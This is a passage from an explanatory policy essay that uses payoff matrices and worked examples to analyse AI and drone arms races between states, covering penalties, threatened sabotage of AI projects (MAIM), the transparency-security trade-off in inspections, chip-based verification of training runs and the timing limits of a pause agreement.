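Katzke and Futerman think states should negotiate separately about military drones, automated cyberwarfare and other narrow systems, because a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable. The payoffs are another reason to treat the two kinds of competition separately. If Norland's targeting software fails, it may kill civilians or Norland's own soldiers, but it will not normally destroy both countries. The shared harm is close to zero, so fear of a common disaster does little to reduce the appeal of a monopoly on drones. The states therefore face the original drone decision, which is a prisoner's dilemma or a security dilemma depending on how much each state values a monopoly.

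*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios about AI safety, includes a case much like Norland's. A defence minister is negotiating with a rival over autonomous strike drones. If both sides accept strict limits, they keep rough military parity. But the minister does best by accelerating while the rival holds back, which would bring prestige and a decisive edge in the air. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma only because its writers chose those payoffs. They are a plausible account of a minister's incentives, but they aren't evidence of what real ministers want.

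One advantage of battlefield competition over a race for superintelligence is that it usually continues. A state that falls a year behind in drones can often catch up, so the threat of a response can sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, but a state that loses a race for superintelligence may never get the chance to respond.

The two kinds of competition overlap. A system that designs bioweapons is narrow, but a pathogen it designs could spread back to the country that released it. An autonomous weapon could start a war between nuclear powers by accident. General systems may also improve drones and targeting long before anyone builds superintelligence. If so, a state that develops them slowly gives up military power every year, and these losses could produce a prisoner's dilemma, as interim returns do in the RAND model.

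### What the disagreement depends on

None of these models measures what American or Chinese leaders believe, so they can't show which game the two countries are in. A government that expects racing to add a 15% risk of catastrophe could be in an assurance game, while one that expects it to add 2% could be in a prisoner's dilemma. Better estimates of this added risk would do more to settle the argument than further surveys of the total risk.

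The value of winning is just as uncertain. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. Either would be extremely complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, the winner's lead over the loser is smaller than advocates of racing assume. In the RAND example, halving this lead would reduce the gain from racing from 2 to 1, so any shared cost above 1 would produce an assurance game.

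Fearon's argument also weakens part of Katzke and Futerman's case, because a rival that keeps its nuclear deterrent has less reason to start a war over AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that without a decisive advantage there would be little reason to race. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders' fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

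The value of winning and the perceived danger may also rise together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise that a lag of months could become permanent. In the LessWrong essay's model, the crossing point depends on the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning, so if both double, it does not move. Taking AI more seriously would therefore help only if governments' fear of losing control grew proportionally faster than the value they placed on winning.

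The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. If Brundage is right, even two countries that understood each other perfectly could suffer a disaster by racing.

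Finally, the two governments may disagree about the risk of losing control. Suppose in the Matrix A example Norland puts the chance at 20% and Estia puts it at 5%. Estia then faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it builds regardless of what Norland does. Norland expects this and builds too. They would race even if each knew exactly what the other wanted.

To stop this race, Norland would have to change Estia's mind about the technology. A warning might not be enough, because Norland would want Estia to fear AI even if Norland thought AI was safe. Estia would have more reason to believe experimental results that its own scientists could reproduce.

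## What do enforcement and changed payoffs achieve?

Changing Estia's mind about a technology is one way to change its payoffs. According to Oye, American negotiators tried something similar in the first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, when they set out to teach their counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. But Norland can also leave Estia's beliefs alone and change the consequences of its choice, so that Estia loses more by cheating or gains more from restraint.

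Without courts to enforce their agreements, states can answer cheating in kind, impose sanctions, withdraw benefits that the cheat enjoys, or threaten force.

### Punishment without a court

States can practise reciprocity, or answering in kind, without outside help, and tit-for-tat and the grim trigger are both forms of it. Oye points out that repeated play requires that this year's choice leave next year's choice much the same. Military budgets roughly fit this condition, since a state that overspends this year faces a similar decision next year. A surprise attack does not when attack has the advantage, because the victim may have far fewer options afterwards.

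Reciprocity also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. Reciprocity also requires governments to be able to change course. Arms makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when the cancellation would reciprocate a rival's move, so leaders may find it easier to win domestic support for one fixed policy than for tit-for-tat.

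A state can link a one-time decision to one that recurs. In Oye's example, a government fears a one-time loss if another country devalues its currency. It can threaten to retaliate in trade, where the two countries deal with each other year after year.

States can also split a bargain into stages. A buyer who owes $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil may be tempted to take the oil and not pay. If the oil comes in thirty deliveries and the buyer must pay for each before receiving the next, it can steal only $1 billion worth at a time, and it would lose the other twenty-nine deliveries by stealing the first. Norland and Estia could scrap their drones in batches for the same reason. Scrapping in batches would help less if a few hidden drones were enough to win a war.

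International institutions can support these arrangements by defining violations and collecting information. In the concluding essay of the 1985 collection that Oye introduced, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane suggest, by his account, that institutions can reinforce reciprocity and that states have made cooperation more likely by relying on both.

### How much a penalty helps

The detection threshold for Matrix A assumed that a cheat loses only the agreement itself. Suppose that Estia also pays a one-time penalty, *F*, in the year after Norland catches it. Its expected loss from cheating is then *q* × δ[(R − P)/(1 − δ) + *F*], and it complies if

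***q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ[(R − P) + (1 − δ)*F*]).**

**Chance of detection needed in Matrix A**

| Weight on next year (δ) | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | impossible | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The penalty makes the most difference to impatient governments, which may not mind losing the agreement but do mind a heavy cost next year.

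The term (1 − δ)*F* converts the penalty into a yearly loss. At δ = 0.6, a single penalty of 5 has the same deterrent effect as permanently ending a trade deal worth 2 a year. Sanctions and lost benefits are therefore interchangeable in principle, and the choice depends on which Norland can impose.

No penalty can replace detection altogether. At δ = 0.6, the penalty has to be about 28 if Norland catches only 10% of violations, and about 330 if it catches 1%. Such penalties are also dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they catch a cheat in 10% of years but accuse an innocent state in 5% of years, and the penalty follows either way. Deterring Estia would now take a penalty of about 67. Even if Estia complied, it would have a 5% chance of incurring that penalty next year, an expected loss worth 2 today. This would cancel the 2 a year that Estia gains from mutual restraint, so the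 treaty would be worth no more to it than an arms race.

### Who carries out the punishment?

A penalty deters Estia only to the extent that Estia expects it. If Estia thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will impose it, a penalty of 5 counts as 2.5, and the required chance of detection at δ = 0.6 rises from 33% to 44%. Estia has good reason to doubt that others will act, because a state that stops trading with a cheat also loses its own profits from that trade.

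Adding more states to an agreement could spread this cost, but Oye gives several reasons why cooperation gets harder as membership grows. Negotiation takes more effort, because each government has to work out what all the others want. The chance of including an unreliable member also rises. If each state is 98% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 96% with two states but only 67% with twenty.

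Punishment also becomes harder to aim at a cheater as more states join an agreement. If one of twenty states cheats, the other nineteen can respond by arming, but this threatens everyone. Under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against its whole alliance.

Shared rules can help direct punishment at the cheat. Japan and the members of NATO used a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union. Its list of banned exports made clear what counted as a violation, so members had no need to retaliate over goods not on it. But an embargo is fragile, because a single supplier that breaks it can give the target the technology it wants.

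A very strong state could do the punishing alone. But, as Jervis observes, a state that would lose little if cooperation collapsed gives others few guarantees of its good behaviour. Estia might fear such an enforcer more than it feared Norland.

### Changing the four payoffs

Penalties come after the cheating, but Norland and Estia could also change in advance what each outcome is worth. The table shows what several changes to Matrix A would do at δ = 0.6.

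| Change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| T falls from 5 to 4 | 0.33 |
| R rises from 3 to 4, for states that comply | 0.22 |
| R rises from 3 to 4, but undetected cheats benefit too | 0.44 |
| P falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.53 |
| S rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.67 |

**Shrinking the prize for defecting (T)** by 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 5. If T falls below R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A state can lower its own T by giving a hostage, something it would lose by breaking its word. Oye describes how allies station troops on a troubled frontier for this purpose, and how firms buy specialised machinery that would be useless if a partnership ended. Announcing an agreement publicly does the same on a smaller scale, because the state then loses more by breaking it.

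A drawback of hostages is that they also expose the state that gives them. A country that reorganises its economy around trade shows that it means to keep its markets open, but it suffers more if its partners close theirs.

States could also agree to share the prize, which made a pause easier in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But the winner would have to honour that promise after winning, when it may be strong enough to refuse.

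**Shared benefits (R).** Raising R reduces the gain from cheating and increases what a cheat stands to lose. Getting both effects is hard, because withholding a benefit from cheats requires knowing who they are. If Estia can collect the benefit while secretly building drones, T rises along with R and only the second effect remains.

**Protecting the side that restrains itself (raising S)** reduces the trust that a state needs in an assurance game, but does not deter cheating. Suppose Norland has the payoffs of Matrix B with S = −5, and an ally promises to lend it air defences if Estia arms. If this raises S to −1, the trust Norland needs falls from 75% to 50%.

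Jervis gives an example from outside arms control, a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Many were willing to stay as long as most of the others did, but were afraid of being among the last to leave, when property would be worth least. The guarantee would have reduced that danger, and so their reason to hurry, even though it might seem to encourage leaving.

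**A worse arms race (P).** If mutual arming becomes less attractive, a cheat loses more when cooperation ends. But if P falls far enough, as when it drops to −1 in Matrix A, each state would rather be the only one unarmed than have both armed. The game is then Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Norland's threat to keep arming for good if Estia cheats becomes hard to believe, because Norland would do better to give way. Oye adds that repeated play can make Chicken worse, since a driver may refuse to swerve in one round to make the other swerve in the next.

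He also warns that an apparent failure of cooperation may be a *Deadlock*, in which at least one state prefers racing to mutual restraint (P > R). Threatening to end the agreement is useless against such a state, since it wants the agreement to end. Only a penalty or benefit large enough to reverse its preference could help.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the best-known attempt in arms control to raise the value of restraint. Under part of the treaty, states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology in return for other states' promise not to pursue the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps pass on the knowledge and make civilian programmes safer.

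Stafford and Trager (2022) consider the treaty remarkably successful in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might increase enormously within a decade. About 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without nuclear weapons. These numbers do not show how much the bargain contributed, because many states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some researchers think civilian assistance helped weapons technology spread.

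Stafford and Trager model a similar exchange for AI. A leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The laggard no longer spends money repeating the leader's work or risks repeating its mistakes, and the leader faces less pressure to deploy new systems in a hurry.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard can keep it out of a race when payments cannot. Suppose Norland is two years ahead of Estia and offers it an annual payment to stop its research. After five years Estia would be seven years behind with no hope of catching up, so Norland could stop paying. Estia foresees this and refuses. A single large payment also fails, because Estia can take the money and continue its research. If Norland shares its knowledge instead, Estia stays about two years behind and can rejoin the race if Norland breaks its promise.

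Whether a leader can persuade a laggard not to compete therefore depends on the size of the gap between them. When small advances in AI bring little immediate benefit, a deal is possible if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are more valuable and the prize for reaching the most powerful AI first is also large, only a laggard close enough to threaten the leader can get a deal. Under some conditions, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

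Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. A leader could hide a discovery but would often have to forgo the profits from turning it into a product. Their model leaves two practical problems open. Negotiators would need a way to measure research, perhaps by requiring the leader to hand over everything it had produced up to a certain date. They would also need discoveries that were useful to the laggard without bringing it closer to the forbidden technology. Nuclear negotiators could start from the difference between a power station and a bomb, though critics worry about leakage even there. With general-purpose AI, the same knowledge may improve both commercial and dangerous systems.

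### Enforcement by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a harsher way to change the payoffs. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Because each state knows this, they argue, none will try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. The threatened responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

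In the nuclear version, states threaten to punish an attack that has already happened. Under MAIM, they threaten to stop a project from succeeding, which lowers T. Suppose that Estia has the payoffs of Matrix A, but gets 1 instead of 5 if it builds alone and Norland disables its project. Building alone is then worse for Estia than mutual restraint if Norland's chance of stopping the project is above 50%. To stop it, Norland has to notice in time, decide to act and succeed. If each of these is 80% likely once the one before has happened, the overall chance is 51%, just enough to deter Estia. If each is 70% likely, the overall chance is only 34%, and Estia builds.

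*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of a situation that may soon exist, and says it does not recommend attacking other countries' AI facilities. The plan's proponents are more openly prescriptive in a TIME opinion article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which says that the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against destabilising projects, and should expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

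### Can states see enough to deter?

Critics have concentrated on whether a state would notice a dangerous project in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dangerous project, and order sabotage. They might also miss a new design that needed no unusual hardware, and do nothing until it was too late.

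According to the commentary, chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms and the efficient use of data, which are harder to watch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its low cost surprised senior American officials and many leading developers. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for a government to understand, or in one of many separate laboratories. Closer spying would help, but the spies could also steal research, and a state with something to hide could spread false information about its progress.

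These doubts could make MAIM unstable even if neither state was trying to dominate the other. If Estia expects Norland to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, Estia has a reason to attack first. Norland can work this out, which gives it a reason to attack even earlier.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the plan with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The key assumption is that outsiders can detect a project while there is still time to stop it from leading to smarter-than-human systems. If they can detect it only after that, a government's willingness to act will not help.

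Supporters of MAIM have two main replies. The first, from *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), assumes that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without MAIM, so the practical task is to make those threats stable. This answers the charge that MAIM creates a new danger, but it doesn't show that governments can monitor each other's AI development well enough to manage the danger.

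The other reply is that visibility can improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it, but notes that states can increase both abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise want states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They also suggest that AI could eventually help with verification when development needs fewer computers. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that such tools do not yet exist and may arrive after the dangerous stage has passed.

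### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Suppose that Norland has discovered Estia's project. If Norland attacks and Estia backs down, Norland gets 2. If the attack starts a war, Norland gets −15. If Norland does nothing, Estia succeeds and Norland gets S. Attacking is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below about 12% when S = 0, or below about 41% when S = −5.

MAIM therefore depends on states believing that losing the race would be terrible. If Fearon is right that a well-prepared loser could keep its nuclear deterrent, S is not so low, and Estia may reasonably doubt that Norland would risk a war. A government that wanted its threats to be believed would have a reason to exaggerate what superintelligence could do, but this exaggeration might also make racing look more attractive.

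The risk of war depends on which means of disruption are available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on threats of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. In the example, Norland would do nothing even at S = −5 if stronger defences left it with only an option with a 50% risk of war.

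### When the target is afraid

All these threats rest on the assumption that Estia will seek an advantage unless it is stopped. If Estia is a security seeker, a threat can give it a reason to arm. Jervis makes a similar point about the stag hunt. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to expect him to desert, and so more likely to desert themselves.

Suppose Estia has the payoffs of Matrix B with S = −5, so it needs 75% trust, and initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland is expansionist. Norland then builds up forces for disabling Estian projects. If an expansionist Norland would do this with 90% probability and a security-seeking one with 25%, Estia's estimate of the chance that Norland is expansionist rises to 29%, and its trust falls to 71%, below the 75% it needs.

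However, the threat also makes arming alone less attractive. If Norland would certainly detect Estia's arming and impose a penalty of 5, T falls from 3 to −2, and the trust Estia needs falls to 46%. Estia then holds back, although it trusts Norland less than before. The threat works because Estia can avoid the penalty by holding back.

The result reverses if Norland could use the same forces against Estia even when Estia had kept its promise. If this makes being the only side to show restraint so dangerous that S drops to −20, Estia needs 75% trust again, and it arms. Norland would do better with a punishment that threatens only violators, such as the loss of shared technology. If it does rely on force, it has to convince Estia that it will leave permitted projects alone. The clear thresholds for action that the AI Frontiers commentary calls for would help, because Estia cannot be sure of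 staying within the limits unless it knows what they are.

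## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

Norland needs evidence before it punishes Estia for cheating, and it could get some by sending inspectors into every Estian factory, barracks and laboratory. But an inspector who confirms that a hangar holds no strike drones also sees how thick its roof is, where the guards stand and what else is parked inside. Norland's air force would find that information useful in a war.

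Inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets, weakening the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this transparency-security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspection. They set out to explain why states so often refuse.

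### How much inspection is too much?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers to divide whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as war or its own arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Inspectors make secret investment easier to detect but may also improve the monitoring state's chances in a war.

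Monitoring under an agreement must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than comply.

Suppose Norland and Estia play Matrix A every year at δ = 0.8, so that a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter Estia from cheating. The agreement is worth 15 to Norland, and an arms race is worth 5. Without inspections, attacking Estia would be worth only 4 to Norland, but every 10 percentage points of detection reveal enough to raise that value by 2. Norland then prefers the agreement to attacking as long as the chance of detection stays below 55%, so the agreement can hold anywhere between 25% and 55%. If every 10 points raised the value of attacking by 6 instead, the upper limit would be about 18%, and inspections good enough to deter Estia would tempt Norland to attack.

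An innocent Estia would refuse those inspections, and Norland could not tell its refusal from a guilty one.

If satellites and spies can provide the 25% on their own, no inspectors are necessary. Coe and Vaynman call such an agreement a *closed deal*. They call an agreement that needs the inspected state's cooperation an *open deal*, and Estia's secrets matter only for this second kind.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In the calculations for Matrix A, however, even certain detection failed to deter cheating at δ = 0.4. The results differ partly because the rounds in Coe and Vaynman's model are short, so a state that cheats gains little before the other side reacts. They also reason that a deal leaves the monitoring state no worse off militarily than it would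 be without one. That would not be true of Norland if it had closed its drone factories to comply.

The severity of the trade-off depends on both the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on building bombs from it. Production is slow and needs a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Assembly can be quick and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has less to lose from inspection than one whose army runs the factories and whose government hides the state of the economy.

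A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both states would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep everything else secret.

### Palaces, battleships and satellites

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, which cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.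 In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

The recordings are strong evidence that Iraq feared the inspectors for reasons other than guilt. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is less certain, because the US government had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might have wanted him gone even after a clean report.

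Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Aircraft were harder to check, because a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that close supervision made it possible to tell the two apart, but Britain would not accept such supervision itself. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it worried that France would stop believing in British protection if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

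In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze missile numbers, but they succeeded in the first strategic arms limitation talks a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary.

### Four kinds of technology

Another explanation for that success is that the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar-looking pads. By the 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on large, well-known launch sites. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe attribute this difference to policy. The military wanted missiles that could survive an attack, while the space agencies wanted rockets that could lift heavy loads.

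In earlier research, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability here means how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration means how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. Some technologies changed category as they developed.

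| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspection exposes secrets, but states need little of it. Examples: warships, tanks |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | States need close inspection, but it exposes few other secrets. Example: nuclear fuel | "Dead zone": states need close inspection and cannot afford it. Examples: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

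Nuclear fuel shows why the second property matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only an inspector on site can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector inside one learns little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the country's other defences. Nearly all states have since accepted nuclear inspections.

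Satellites fall in the dead zone, where weapons are hard to identify and inspections would reveal too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. By then satellites were guiding conventional forces and serving many industries, so inspecting them would have revealed far more than whether they carried weapons.

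The first talks to fail had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles. This favours Vaynman and Volpe's explanation, which is based on technology, over the alternative that the talks failed because relations between the superpowers worsened that year. The evidence for their general rule is weaker, because only five of their technologies fall in the dead zone and they judged for themselves which ones belonged there.

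The classification is bad news for Norland and Estia. Drones are now in the dead zone because commercial and military models resemble each other and both have many uses.

### Two treaties

Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone that states have agreed a treaty on. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, using a civilian pharmaceutical organisation as cover for much of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the programme until 1992.

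Inspectors would have made cheating riskier, but Iraq's record suggests that they could easily have missed it. Even with inspectors in the country, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War. The programme came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape detection by satellites, so the two sides needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories, and decided they could not accept it.

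In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor for its exit that would detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A cheat could still have hidden some violations, but the negotiators judged the remaining risk acceptable.

According to Coe and Vaynman, this shows that a deal becomes possible when the trade-off becomes mild. However, the Soviet Union also gained a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect military power. Different people were now judging the value of the secrets, which had not fallen. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by domestic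 upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it claimed could also fire cruise missiles. American officials answered that the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

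The treaty's collapse is therefore weak evidence against inspection, because the disputed missile appeared after the inspectors had gone. It is stronger evidence that detecting a violation is not enough. American intelligence found what it believed was a violation, but Washington had no way to prove its case to Moscow and no penalty that changed Russian policy. Inspectors might not have settled the other accusation, since nobody can see from outside what software a launcher runs.

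The wider record is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker, earlier systems did worse. For example, the original nuclear inspections, which concentrated on sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record.

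### Inspecting software

Suppose Norland and Estia agree that a human must approve every drone strike. An Estian drone that needs approval to strike and one that does not can have the same wings, cameras and explosives, and differ only in their software, which Estia can change after the inspectors leave.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI as a whole is in the arms control dead zone. They also expect AI to make many other weapons harder to recognise, for two reasons. A military could convert a civilian system in hours instead of months, because it would be retraining software rather than rebuilding a factory. And a machine without a crew needs no cabin or life support, which have helped distinguish warships and military aircraft. In one of their examples, a cargo ship with AI navigation and added missile launchers becomes a warship that looks like any other freighter.

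Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but they might also learn how Estia's drones choose targets and how to fool them. Vaynman and Volpe think verifying limits on AI models would probably require states to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the rest of a country's defences.

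### Inspecting computers

Compliance is easier to check if inspectors look for large-scale training instead of software, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips, and a state cannot copy a data centre the way it can copy a program.

Katzke and Futerman, who consider the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, think that a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from other uses of AI. This is compatible with the dead zone if the dead zone applies to AI in general and their claim applies only to superintelligence projects. A treaty on everything AI can do would have to cover drones, freighters and hospital software, while a treaty on the largest training projects would cover far fewer sites.

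Baker concentrates on these projects and considers a system in which mechanisms built into advanced chips would help show whether a training run had followed the rules. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners claimed and that nobody had tampered with them, without having to read the data. The sensor at the INF missile factory similarly gave inspectors one piece of information and little else.

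He then compares the likely objections with what states accepted in nuclear arms control:

- **Secrecy.** States might have to disclose the locations of their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost no more than, or about as much as, states already accept for nuclear inspections.
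- **Lack of precedent.** Every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors covered medium-range missiles before they covered long-range ones, for example.

The comparison holds only if engineers can make the chip mechanisms secure, private and affordable, which Baker said would take more research. He also noted that governments currently treat AI security as a fairly low priority and so may tolerate less inconvenience than they did over nuclear weapons.

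More recent plans combine several kinds of check. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Research would also be transparent. Transparent research is harder to reconcile with secrecy than chip counts are, because the results would help a rival if the agreement failed.

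Baker's disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe thus depends on the technical question of whether an outsider can learn how a computer is being used without learning what is on it. If this is possible, large-scale training resembles nuclear fuel, which is hard to judge from outside but can be inspected safely; otherwise it is more like satellites, which can't be inspected without revealing secrets. Even if safe inspection is possible, two problems would remain. Better algorithms may allow dangerous systems to be trained on fewer chips, so a limit based on the size of a training run would have to be lowered over time. And once a model exists, inspectors can learn little from counting chips about whether an army has put it in a drone.

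### An agreement with a clock

Gan models a different problem, caused by growing computing power. In the model, two countries pause their most advanced AI research when one is six months ahead. Their data centres keep growing during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumed research would therefore progress faster late in the pause than at the start, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

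At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up through a secret project. This is longer than its six-month lag because, in the model, much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months. The leader has to discover the project within that time for its response to matter.

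Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. A country that cheats gets P if it is caught in time and T if it is not, compared with R if both countries comply. It gains nothing by cheating when the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 32%. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more. Each country will pay at most R − P, or 1.5, for monitoring, because beyond that it would rather race.

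| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The limit falls at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for them. The next table shows how other assumptions change this date.

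| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
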